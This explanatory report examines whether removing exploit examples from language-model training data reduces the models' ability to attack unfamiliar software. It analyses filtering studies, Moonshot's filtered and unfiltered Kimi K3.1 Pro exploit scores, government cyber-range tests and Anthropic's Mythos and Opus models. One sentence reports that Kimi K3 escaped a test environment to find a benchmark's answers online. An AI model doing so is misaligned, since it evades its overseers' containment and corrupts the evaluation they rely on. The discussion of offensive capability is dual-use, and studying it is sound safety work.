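# Does removing exploit examples from training data stop AI models from attacking unfamiliar software?

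## What is removed, what is unseen, and what a decisive test would compare

Large language models learn from text and code, much of it from the public internet. Some of that material teaches attacks on software, such as working attack code, accounts of break-ins, and practice hacking tasks with their solutions. Data filtering means removing selected material before training, and a few developers now use it to remove hacking material. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced the model's reduced hacking ability in October 2026. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026) reports that Tencent has put similar limits on its model Hy4. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters, run them and train them further.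 Once a company releases such a model, it cannot monitor how people use it or take it back, so it has good reason to keep hacking skill out of the model from the start.

Removing exploit examples from training data stops a model from copying those attacks. But much of the software worth attacking hardly appears in public data, including in-house programs, legacy systems, and the controllers in factories and power plants. Even an unfiltered model has read few attacks on any one of these long-tail systems. The effect of filtering there depends on whether models attack software by adapting attacks they remember or by working out new ones.

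### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is the input or code that turns the vulnerability into an actual breach. Getting from one to the other takes a good deal of work, which the security benchmark *CyberDualEval* (2026) divides into three grades. A security analysis explains the flaw's type, its cause and the component it affects. A proof of concept is a minimal input showing that the flaw is real, often by crashing the program. Only the third grade, the exploit, gives an attacker something to use. One of the benchmark's 430 tasks concerns a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP, where poor error handling could cause a write outside the proper area of memory. A proof of concept for that flaw crashes PHP under a memory-checking tool but gives an attacker nothing beyond the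 crash. Public repositories use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, which makes it harder to filter out exploits and keep the rest.

An n-day is a flaw that a vendor or researcher has disclosed, and it stays dangerous until owners install the fix. A zero-day is a flaw the vendor does not yet know about. A language model's training data contains nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, so an n-day disclosed after that date is as absent from training as a zero-day. The n-day is still the easier target, because a published fix points to where the flaw was.

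### How developers train and filter

A model can acquire security skill at any stage of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of general text. Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected data. Post-training follows, with fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and a reward strengthens whatever succeeded. RL for coding often uses tasks that a program can check automatically. *MiST* (2026) describes models that learn cybersecurity in mid-training and then go through two rounds of post-training. Filtering only the pretraining data would not stop them from learning it in mid-training.

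An exploit example is any training material that shows an attack on a flaw. *RedSage* (2026) gives an idea of what there is to remove. To make a model better at security, its developers collected 28,637 high-quality samples, including write-ups of penetration tests (attacks carried out with the owner's permission), descriptions of hacking techniques and examples of the data an attack delivers. They also collected ordinary Linux manuals, which they judged useful for the same purpose even though the manuals are not exploit examples.

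The best-documented filter comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes its two steps. First, a language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers that experts had marked as related to biological threats. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks, and about 92 percent of the pretraining documents did. A classifier, here a small model trained on labelled examples, then estimated the probability that each remaining document was hazardous. The researchers removed documents that scored above 0.0105, which is little more than a one percent chance of hazard. This threshold removed about 5 percent of the mid-training documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2 percent.

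Every filter removes some harmless documents (false positives) and keeps some hazardous ones (misses). On test documents, the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98 percent of the hazardous ones, but only 44 to 58 percent of what it flagged was hazardous, depending on the test set. The classifier is meant to keep the harmless documents in the training data, but it also lets more hazardous ones through. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same experiment, treats removing too little as the more common worry, since removing a tenth of the training data did little harm to the models' general knowledge.

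Filtering can lose much of its effect when the filter misses relevant documents. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on four specialist subjects, including cybersecurity, and then repeated the test with only half of the training data labelled. The filter treated the unlabelled half as harmless and let it through. On average, the filtered models still predicted text in the forbidden subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85 percent of its training. The paper's alternative to filtering, which confines each subject to a detachable part of the network, lowered that figure to 60 percent.

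A filter can also score well in testing and still fail to reduce what a model knows. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best was a large model following written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed documents and false alarms. The researchers then used it to double-check the results of a classifier that needed less compute. The model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones they had used to test the detectors.

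Software adds another difficulty because attack and defence share so much text. The forum post *on excluding dangerous information from training* proposed removing accounts of specific flaws, whole classes of flaws, attack techniques and hacking tools. A commenter objected that the resulting model would write insecure code. The post's author replied that programmers need to know the common flaws and how to avoid them, but that techniques for exploiting those flaws are of no use in writing safe code. That seems right, but it means a good part of the material would stay in the training data. A finer filter might help a little. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. This suppressed medical knowledge as well as document filtering did, with less harm to other skills. A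 similar filter could in principle remove a few lines of attack code from an otherwise useful article about a software fix.

### Three ways to be absent from training

"The model never saw it" can mean three quite different things.

Suppose someone finds a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, a month after a model's knowledge cutoff. The flaw is unseen, but the model was trained on the kernel's source code, years of discussion about it and reports of many similar flaws, so it only has to find a familiar type of flaw in familiar software.

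A billing program that an electricity company wrote for itself in the 1990s and never published is an example of unseen software. It may well contain an ordinary flaw, such as a missing check on who is allowed to open a customer's record. The model can recognize that kind of flaw, but it has to infer how the program behaves from in-context information, meaning whatever it receives while it works (source code, a manual, the program's responses). Without any of these, it can do little more than probe and guess.

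The hardest case for a model is a whole class of attack missing from its training data. Many websites have had injection flaws, where a program treats text typed into a form as a command to its database. A model that had read everything about databases and web forms except injection would have to work out for itself that a program can mistake data for a command, and that an attacker could exploit this. Most programmers in the 1990s missed the problem even though they knew both technologies.

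Filtering out exploit examples contributes mainly to this last kind of absence. It removes attack ideas but leaves the model's knowledge of particular programs largely intact. Whether the software is familiar varies independently of the filter, since one can test a filtered model on Linux or an unfiltered model on the billing program. An experiment that changes both at once cannot show which change made the attack fail.

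### The claim and two rival pictures

The claim under test concerns two models that differ only in that the developer removed exploit examples from the training data of one. If the claim is true, the filtered model will produce fewer working exploits than the other, and the drop will be larger on unseen software than on seen software. This expected larger drop is why filtering appeals as a way to protect the long tail of unfamiliar software. The reasoning is that a model with no remembered attack to adapt and no familiar program to fall back on should be unable to attack such software.

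*On excluding dangerous information from training* makes an early version of the argument. It concedes that a filtered model might still look up the missing knowledge, or be capable enough to invent it, but expects both to come later than other dangers from AI. One commenter was already worried about a model clever enough to learn hacking from scratch. Looking things up is no longer a distant prospect, since current models routinely work as agents with access to source code and tools. Whether a filtered model could invent the missing knowledge is still disputed.

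If models attack software by adapting similar attacks from their training data, filtering out exploit examples should weaken them most where no close example remains. Some work on detecting flaws suggests that models do rely on such examples. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested models on 834 samples of Linux kernel code from before and after the models' training cutoff. Fine-tuning changed how readily the models called code vulnerable but did not teach them why it was, and their errors were skewed in the same way before and after the cutoff. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that results depended heavily on the make-up of the training data. One model that already reasoned step by step improved from 38 to 54 percent on one test after training on examples, so reasoning had not made the examples redundant. Both papers, however, concern fine-tuned models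 classifying code as vulnerable or safe, which is quite different from building an exploit with tools and repeated attempts.

The rival view is that the model reasons from first principles, working out an attack from how the code behaves without recalling a similar one. If so, filtering should do little to weaken its attacks on any software, familiar or not. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent without internet access tried to reproduce 100 disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel, 58 fixed before the model's training cutoff and 42 fixed after it. The agent did no worse on the later group, although it should have if it had been reciting published write-ups. It did depend on informative notes from the programmers who made the fixes, which suggests that it was reasoning from the material it was given. But the kernel is familiar software, the model's training had presumably included plenty of other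 attacks, and reproducing a flaw falls short of exploiting it.

There is also a position in between, which may be the most realistic. The bugs in *ExploitBench* (2026) are public, and write-ups of them exist, so agents could in principle have recited an answer. *ExploitBench* reports that agents instead recalled general patterns for a class of bug and general ways of building an attack, much as a human specialist would, though it does not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. Such techniques carry over to unfamiliar software better than a remembered attack does, but a thorough filter would remove them too.

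O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. Facts about a virus fit the first description well. Exploit writing fits it only in part, because it draws on programming, which is everywhere in the training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the general point that even a perfect filter does not guarantee the model lacks a harmful skill. If a filter excludes every harmful document, the trained model carries zero information about that particular collection, but it can still be good at the harmful task because safe data can support the same task.

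### The two-by-two test

An experiment that could settle the question needs four measurements. A developer would train one model with exploit examples and one without, then have both attack software that was in the training data and software that was not. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of tasks on which each model produces a working exploit.

| Invented figures | Seen software | Unseen software |
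|---|---|---|
| Exploit examples kept | 60 | 40 |
| Exploit examples removed | 50 | 15 |
| Drop from filtering | 10 | 25 |

The quantity of interest is the drop on unseen software minus the drop on seen software:

D = (40 − 15) − (60 − 50) = 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points.

A positive D supports the claim. The subtraction matters because unseen software may be harder for any model. Comparing only the two figures in the bottom row, 50 and 15, would attribute the whole gap between them to the filter, even though most of that gap exists without it.

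D is informative only alongside the two drops, because it can be zero whether filtering has a small or a large effect. If models reason from first principles, filtering might lower the score on seen software from 60 to 58 and the score on unseen software from 40 to 38. If models rely on portable techniques and the filter removes them, the scores might fall from 60 to 40 and from 40 to 20. D would be zero in both cases. Crude memorisation could make D negative, because the unfiltered model would have ready-made attacks only for seen software, so filtering would lower its score more there. The matching picture predicts a positive D only if the unfiltered model can adapt its remembered attacks to new programs. D also depends on the starting scores. A filter that halves both scores, from 60 to 30 and from 40 to 20, gives a D of −10 although the proportional loss is the same, so a careful study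 would report the proportions too.

D combines the errors of four measurements, so it is noisier than any one of them. With 100 independent tasks per figure in the table, the standard error of D is about 9 points, and a result of 15 points would not be clearly different from zero. With 400 tasks per figure, the standard error falls below 5 points, and the same result would be fairly convincing. Running both models on the same tasks would reduce the error further.

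The two models must also be the same in every other way. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples, and EleutherAI held the models' size and training settings fixed. A cyber version of this test would also have to filter the practice tasks used in RL, give both models the same in-context information, and match the seen and unseen programs for size and type of flaw. It would have to verify that the unseen programs really are unseen. *MiST*, for example, searched the data at every training stage for word sequences that overlapped with its tests.

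No study published by early December 2026 appears to fill all four cells. The closest published filtering experiment on security text seems to be by Roland and colleagues, who removed cybersecurity papers from the training data of models with up to 5 billion parameters. They also removed Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, as a stand-in for a company's private code. But they measured how well the models predicted text in each subject, and had no model attack software. They warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate an unwanted skill from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

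## Kimi K3.1 Pro: a frontier model trained with and without security data

Moonshot AI's October 2026 release of Kimi K3.1 Pro supplies two of the four cells, both for familiar software. The company trained one version of the model with security material and one without, and published both versions' scores at writing exploits for flaws in well-known programs. The filtered version did somewhat worse but was still very good at writing exploits.

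### What Moonshot removed, and why

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, the company's previous large model. Moonshot used far more computing power for post-training than it had for K3, and ran RL across hundreds of kinds of tasks at once. The model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities grew as this training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the RL mix.

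Maier adds that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. Moonshot may not have intended this, but a model rewarded for solving security tasks is still practising security. The material could easily have entered training because large collections of code contain bug reports, fixes and discussions of attacks, and many hacking exercises end in a result that a program can check, which RL for coding needs.

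Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Accounts differ on how much this covered. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the removed material as cyber-related data, which would include a good deal of defensive writing. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), from a Russian security news site, describes it as part of the material on finding vulnerabilities and on offensive operations. Maier points out that the launch post does not describe the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how many documents and tasks Moonshot removed or how many the filter missed.

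Moonshot's stated principle for the decision is that it does not want to release open weights that would, in the words Baptista quotes, "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that the company ranked K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had already been publicly available for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that the capability should spread gradually.

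This limit is relative. An open model can be a strong attacker as long as some closed models are stronger, and the limit loosens each time a closed developer releases a stronger model. Moonshot was therefore not trying to build a model that could not write exploits, and it would be unfair to judge the filter by that standard. For the same reason, the release provides little evidence about how much a more thorough filter could reduce a model's ability to write exploits.

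Moonshot may also have faced outside pressure. Baptista notes that the week before, China had proposed new export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Whether the proposal influenced Moonshot's choice is unknown.

### The exploit test

Moonshot measured the effect of the removal on an internal benchmark called xdev-bench-hard. Antipov lists the software it covers:

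- the Linux kernel
- Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers
- JavaScriptCore, the engine that runs scripts in Apple's Safari browser
- Exim, a mail server
- VirGL, which gives virtual machines access to graphics hardware

The flaws are real and had recently become public. For each task, the model received the program's source code, its compiled binary and a short hint. It then had to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever instructions the attacker chooses, and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The usual protections against such attacks stayed on. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, with no strict limit on time or on how much text it could generate.

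xdev-bench-hard measures the ability to produce full exploits, since a crash alone does not count. It is a much weaker test of finding flaws, because the hint narrows the search. Antipov rightly warns that a score of 81 percent does not mean Kimi could break into eight out of ten arbitrary programs. An attacker targeting a company's private software would usually have neither the source code nor a hint.

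Because the flaws were public, an agent with internet access might also have looked up how others had exploited them. This is a realistic worry with Moonshot's models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and went online to find a benchmark's answers. Moonshot ran xdev-bench-hard in an isolated environment, which should have prevented the model from looking up exploits.

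Constantin gives scores for four models. The last column below is an inference from the percentages.

| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if there were 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, security data removed (the released model) | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scores between the two versions of K3.1 Pro. The unfiltered version would therefore have been the strongest open model in the group, but the released, filtered version scores below V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's handling of security data is unknown, so V4.1-Flash's score is not evidence about the effect of filtering.

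### Working the numbers

K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points higher than K3 when trained with the security data (90.5 vs. 33.3 percent) and 47.7 points higher when trained without it (81.0 vs. 33.3 percent). About 83 percent of the improvement (47.7 / 57.2) therefore remained after filtering. The filter looks more effective when measured by failure rate, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent.

Both figures are correct. They look different because the unfiltered model was already close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to show. Statisticians often handle this by comparing odds. K3 solved one task for every two it failed. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro solved 9.5 for every one it failed, and the filtered version solved 4.25. On a logarithmic scale of odds, about 73 percent of the gain remained after filtering. This is still most of the gain, but it makes the filter look somewhat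 more effective than it does in raw points.

Allowing three attempts also makes the weakening look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, which is unrealistic, a model that solves 90.5 percent of tasks within three attempts would succeed on about 54 percent of single attempts, and one that solves 81.0 percent would succeed on about 43 percent. The gap would be nearly 12 points, compared with 9.5 points over three attempts. An attacker with only one chance before an alarm goes off might notice that gap, but one who can retry indefinitely hardly would.

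A more serious problem is the size of the test. None of the news accounts gives the number of tasks, but all four percentages are multiples of 1/21, rounded to one decimal place. Unless the test had more than about 220 tasks, a score of 33.3 percent is possible only if the number of tasks is divisible by 3, and 85.7 percent only if it is divisible by 7. If every task counted equally and every model attempted the same set, xdev-bench-hard probably had 21 tasks, or a small multiple of 21 such as 42 or 63.

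The two versions differ by only two of the 21 tasks, with 19 solved against 17. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally good. That probability is about 0.66, so a gap like this would be unremarkable even if the filter had no effect. At the same solve rates, it would be about 0.35 with 42 tasks and 0.20 with 63. Well over a hundred tasks would be needed before the difference became hard to attribute to chance.

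Both versions attempted the same tasks, but looking only at the tasks where their results differed does not help much. In the case most favourable to the filter, the filtered version failed two tasks that the other solved and solved none that the other failed. If the filter had no effect, two differing tasks would still both favour the same version half the time.

Antipov attributes the 9.5-point difference to deliberate intervention rather than chance, and Maier calls the effect measurable but limited. Twenty-one tasks are too few to support either description, or to show that the filter barely works. A rough 95 percent interval for its true effect runs from a gain of about 11 points to a loss of about 30, and a 30-point loss would be substantial. The evidence for an improvement over K3 is much stronger. If K3 solved 7 of 21 tasks and the released model solved 17, the probability of so large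 a gap by chance is about 0.004. So the only reliable result is that a model whose later training had been filtered for security data was still far better at writing exploits than its predecessor.

### What the removal left in the model

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, and the removal of security data covered mid-training and RL, so K3's broad pretraining was apparently unfiltered. Both versions of K3.1 Pro would then have inherited whatever K3 learned from attack write-ups on the public internet. The comparison is therefore between a model trained on a lot of security material and one trained on less.

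Any security data the filter missed would make the comparison even less clear. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, the supposedly filtered models kept most of their ability in the forbidden subjects. Moonshot's filter may have been much better, but nobody outside the company can tell without figures for what it caught.

The choice of software also limits the result. The flaws were recent, so K3 may well not have seen them, but the programs are among the most studied in the world. All five are open source, so K3's pretraining data presumably included their code and accounts of earlier attacks on them. Having read about many old flaws in a JavaScript engine, for example, gives a model a good start on a new one.

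Moonshot ran only the seen-software half of the two-by-two test, where it measured a drop of 9.5 points, so we can't tell from its figures whether the drop would be larger on unseen software such as an in-house billing program or a pump controller. The results could be consistent with either explanation of how models attack software. If models adapt remembered attacks, unfiltered pretraining and familiar targets would explain why the filtered version did so well. It could also have done well by reasoning from first principles, since the source code and the hint would have given it most of what it needed.

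Someone might also restore the lost skill by training the released model further on security data. Antipov notes that no one knows how hard this would be, and that Moonshot offered no independent evidence that its method withstands such training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this property, which researchers call tamper resistance, on their filtered biology models. It matters less for K3.1 Pro because the model had little skill to restore. Fully restoring it might let the model complete only two more of this benchmark's 21 tasks.

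### Does coding skill carry over to attacks?

According to Antipov, Moonshot explains the high score by saying that a model that gets better at programming, debugging and long sequences of actions also gets better at cyber tasks, even when its developer has stopped training it on them. This is plausible because to write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code closely, guess what the program will do, test the guess and fix what went wrong, much as it does when it repairs an ordinary bug.

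Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent on an internal test of long coding tasks, about 5 points above K3's 55.95 percent. On exploits, the filtered version gained almost 48 points. This much larger gain suggests that exploit writing may not simply follow general coding skill.

One possible explanation is that an exploit requires many steps to go right in a row. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete it about 35 percent of the time, while a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete it about 82 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but they show how a modest general improvement could greatly improve results on exploit tasks. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so their point gains aren't directly comparable.

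Another possible explanation, less comfortable for Moonshot, is that K3 learned many attack techniques in pretraining but was not persistent or careful enough to use them. RL on ordinary coding tasks could then have made it persistent enough to do so. In that case, general skill did carry over, but only because the model had already seen exploit examples. Filtering the pretraining data might then have made a much larger difference than filtering the later stages did. Comparing Moonshot's two versions cannot distinguish this explanation from the company's own, because both had the same pretraining.

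Maier is more sceptical about what the company achieved than about its explanation. He values the comparison because developers rarely publish one, but he considers the result more modest than Moonshot made it sound. A score of 81 percent on real exploit tasks is high for a model that anyone can download. He also cautions that Moonshot measured how far it trails the closed models on its own benchmark, which outsiders cannot check. Because so little is known about the data and compute, he sees no way to attribute the model's gains to anything more specific than more and better RL.

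Maier also concludes from the release that offensive skill emerges from general training data. Moonshot's evidence does not quite establish this, because the company found security text and tasks mixed in with the general material, and the unfiltered version had learned from them directly. The filtered version's improvement over K3 is better evidence, since it came after Moonshot had removed at least much of that material.

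The removal does not seem to have harmed ordinary coding ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents on realistic tasks, the released model scored 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. But measuring the filter's effect would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test. If filtering barely reduced coding performance, Moonshot could presumably filter more strictly next time.

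### The December tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran the first detailed outside test of the released K3.1 Pro's attack skill. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had already tested the earlier Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). For K3.1 Pro, AISI used three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for measuring attack skill, and compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level.

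*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models worked as agents without internet access and with the same tools, including Kali Linux, a version of Linux with built-in security-testing programs. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as released, through Moonshot's online service. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so removing security data had not made it reluctant to attack.

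The first range, called Doing Life, simulates a small company network with basic protections. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and machines sign their network traffic so that others can detect tampering. The model starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step attack. K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished 2 of 10 and reached step 19. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the same counts of finished attempts.

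Doing Life Advanced is harder because the model starts outside the network without a password. AISI deliberately left one vulnerable website exposed, but patched the machines and gave user accounts fewer privileges. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts. Mythos 5 never finished but reached step 21 of 23, and the two models made similar progress on average. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42.

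With so few attempts, no one can say more than "comparable". A model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so the difference between 3 and 2 is not meaningful. Faisal lists AISI's other cautions: the networks had no human or automated defenders, the models were not penalized for setting off alerts, AISI had planted a route for the attacker in both Doing Life ranges, and it did not test exploit development.

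Much of a network attack consists of finding a password, misusing an account's permissions or moving from one machine to the next. Knowledge of how people administer computers helps a great deal with these steps, and a filter aimed at security material would leave most of that knowledge in place. The ranges therefore show how capable the released model is, but they do not test Moonshot's claim about exploits. They also cannot show what the removal did, because AISI had no unfiltered version to compare with. Moonshot appears to have kept that version to itself, so a laboratory that has downloaded the weights cannot repeat the company's comparison. As of early December, no outside group seems to have published a test of the released weights on exploit writing.

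Comparing release dates gives a rough way to look for an effect of the filter. In July 2026, AISI matched open-weight models with closed ones of similar cyber skill and measured the time between their releases. GLM-5.2 was level with the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but would not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro reached the level of Mythos 5 about four and a half months after that model appeared. If the filter had seriously weakened K3.1 Pro's network attacks, the lag should have been longer than usual, but it was near the short end of AISI's range. An unfiltered K3.1 Pro might have caught up even faster.

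AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is a closer test of whether a model can find unseen flaws. It has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges and no planted route, so a model has to discover a way in that the designers did not know about. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed in all 12 of their attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. K3.1 Pro may therefore have failed simply because it is a weaker model than the two that succeeded, rather than because it can follow familiar attacks but cannot invent new ones, which is the weakness that filtering is supposed to create.

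## Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3: does attack skill follow from general skill?

Moonshot explained the filtered K3.1 Pro's high exploit score by saying that attack skill comes with general programming skill. If that is right, removing exploit examples may only delay the skill. Three other models from 2026 are relevant here. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became very good at attacks, although the company had not set out to teach it that. Anthropic tried to limit the skill in Claude Opus 4.7. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was near the frontier on general benchmarks but far behind it at writing exploits.

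### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, largely because it was so good at attacking software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train the model to attack software. They attribute the skill to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities.

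Anthropic's use of the word "explicitly" rules out deliberate training in hacking, but Mythos Preview may still have learned from exploit examples. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. Anthropic cleaned this mix with several filters but gives no breakdown by subject. The public internet text almost certainly included many exploit examples unless Anthropic removed them, which it does not claim to have done. Security tasks may also have ended up in the RL mix, as they did at Moonshot.

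Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. One test uses crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The model has to choose a crash and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file, with some of the browser's usual protections missing. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, or 72 percent of the 250 trials that the system card describes.

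This test makes the jump look broader than it was. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successful runs relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash they started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It could exploit four distinct bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without the two bugs. Anthropic suspects that the model had identified them as promising and wasted its attempts on exploits it could not finish.

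Other tests cover more software and also show a large jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 patched vulnerabilities in open-source programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. With two hours per task and the usual protections off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. The gain was much smaller on CyberGym, where the model receives a description of a known flaw and only has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 67 percent, according to the system card. Opus 4.6 could already reproduce most flaws but could seldom turn one into an exploit.

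Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview against the public evidence. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

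Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a leap in the ability to find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

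General ability jumped at the same time as attack skill. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi describes Anthropic's internal index of general benchmarks, which followed a steady trend until Mythos Preview rose above it. Anthropic cautions that the size of this rise depends on which data go into the index. Mythos Preview is also a larger model than Opus or Sonnet, which thezvi considers reason enough to expect an above-trend result. The two jumps would coincide if attack skill follows from general skill, but also if a larger model made better use of the exploit examples in its training data.

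The Decoder reports that AISI also regards attack skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress, a conclusion it drew after GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in its tests. Because a second company reached the same level, the skill is less likely to have come from a quirk in Anthropic's training data. But tests of finished models cannot show what either company trained them on, and both presumably used much of the same public internet.

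### Opus 4.7: an attempt to hold one skill down

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the general public. According to ITPro, the company said that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them while leaving its other skills alone.

That sentence appears to be nearly all that Anthropic disclosed about the method. The company may have filtered text before pretraining, left security tasks out of RL, or trained the model afterwards to suppress what it had learned. The difference matters because a model with a suppressed skill may still have the knowledge, while a model that never read the material has to work it out. Since we don't know which method Anthropic used, we can't count Opus 4.7 as a test of data filtering. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block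 dangerous requests, but these don't change the model's underlying skill.

The scores below come from Anthropic's launch figures and from news coverage. *Anthropic Opus 4.7* (gentic.news, 2026) gives the newer model's coding score, *Claude Mythos (Opus 5) Leaked* (WaveSpeed) gives the older model's, and The Decoder gives the document-reading scores.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | about 80.8% | 87.6% |
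| OfficeQA Pro (reasoning over documents) | 57.1% | 80.6% |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 73.8% | 73.1% |

The CyberGym score of 73.8 percent for Opus 4.6 is a revision of the 67 percent reported about a week earlier in the Mythos Preview system card. Opus 4.7 would seem to have improved by six points over the earlier score, but it scored 0.7 points below the revised one, a difference well within chance for a test of 1,507 tasks. Its score fell by more on web search, a skill that Anthropic had no evident reason to weaken.

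Opus 4.7 failed about a third fewer coding tasks than Opus 4.6, but its CyberGym score stayed about the same. If its CyberGym failures had fallen by the same proportion, it would have scored about 83 percent, the same as Mythos Preview. By that estimate, the reduction effort lowered its score by about ten points. But benchmarks rarely improve at the same rate, and whatever made Opus 4.7 better at fixing ordinary bugs may not have helped it much in reproducing security flaws. Telling these explanations apart would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction effort, and Anthropic has published no scores for such a model.

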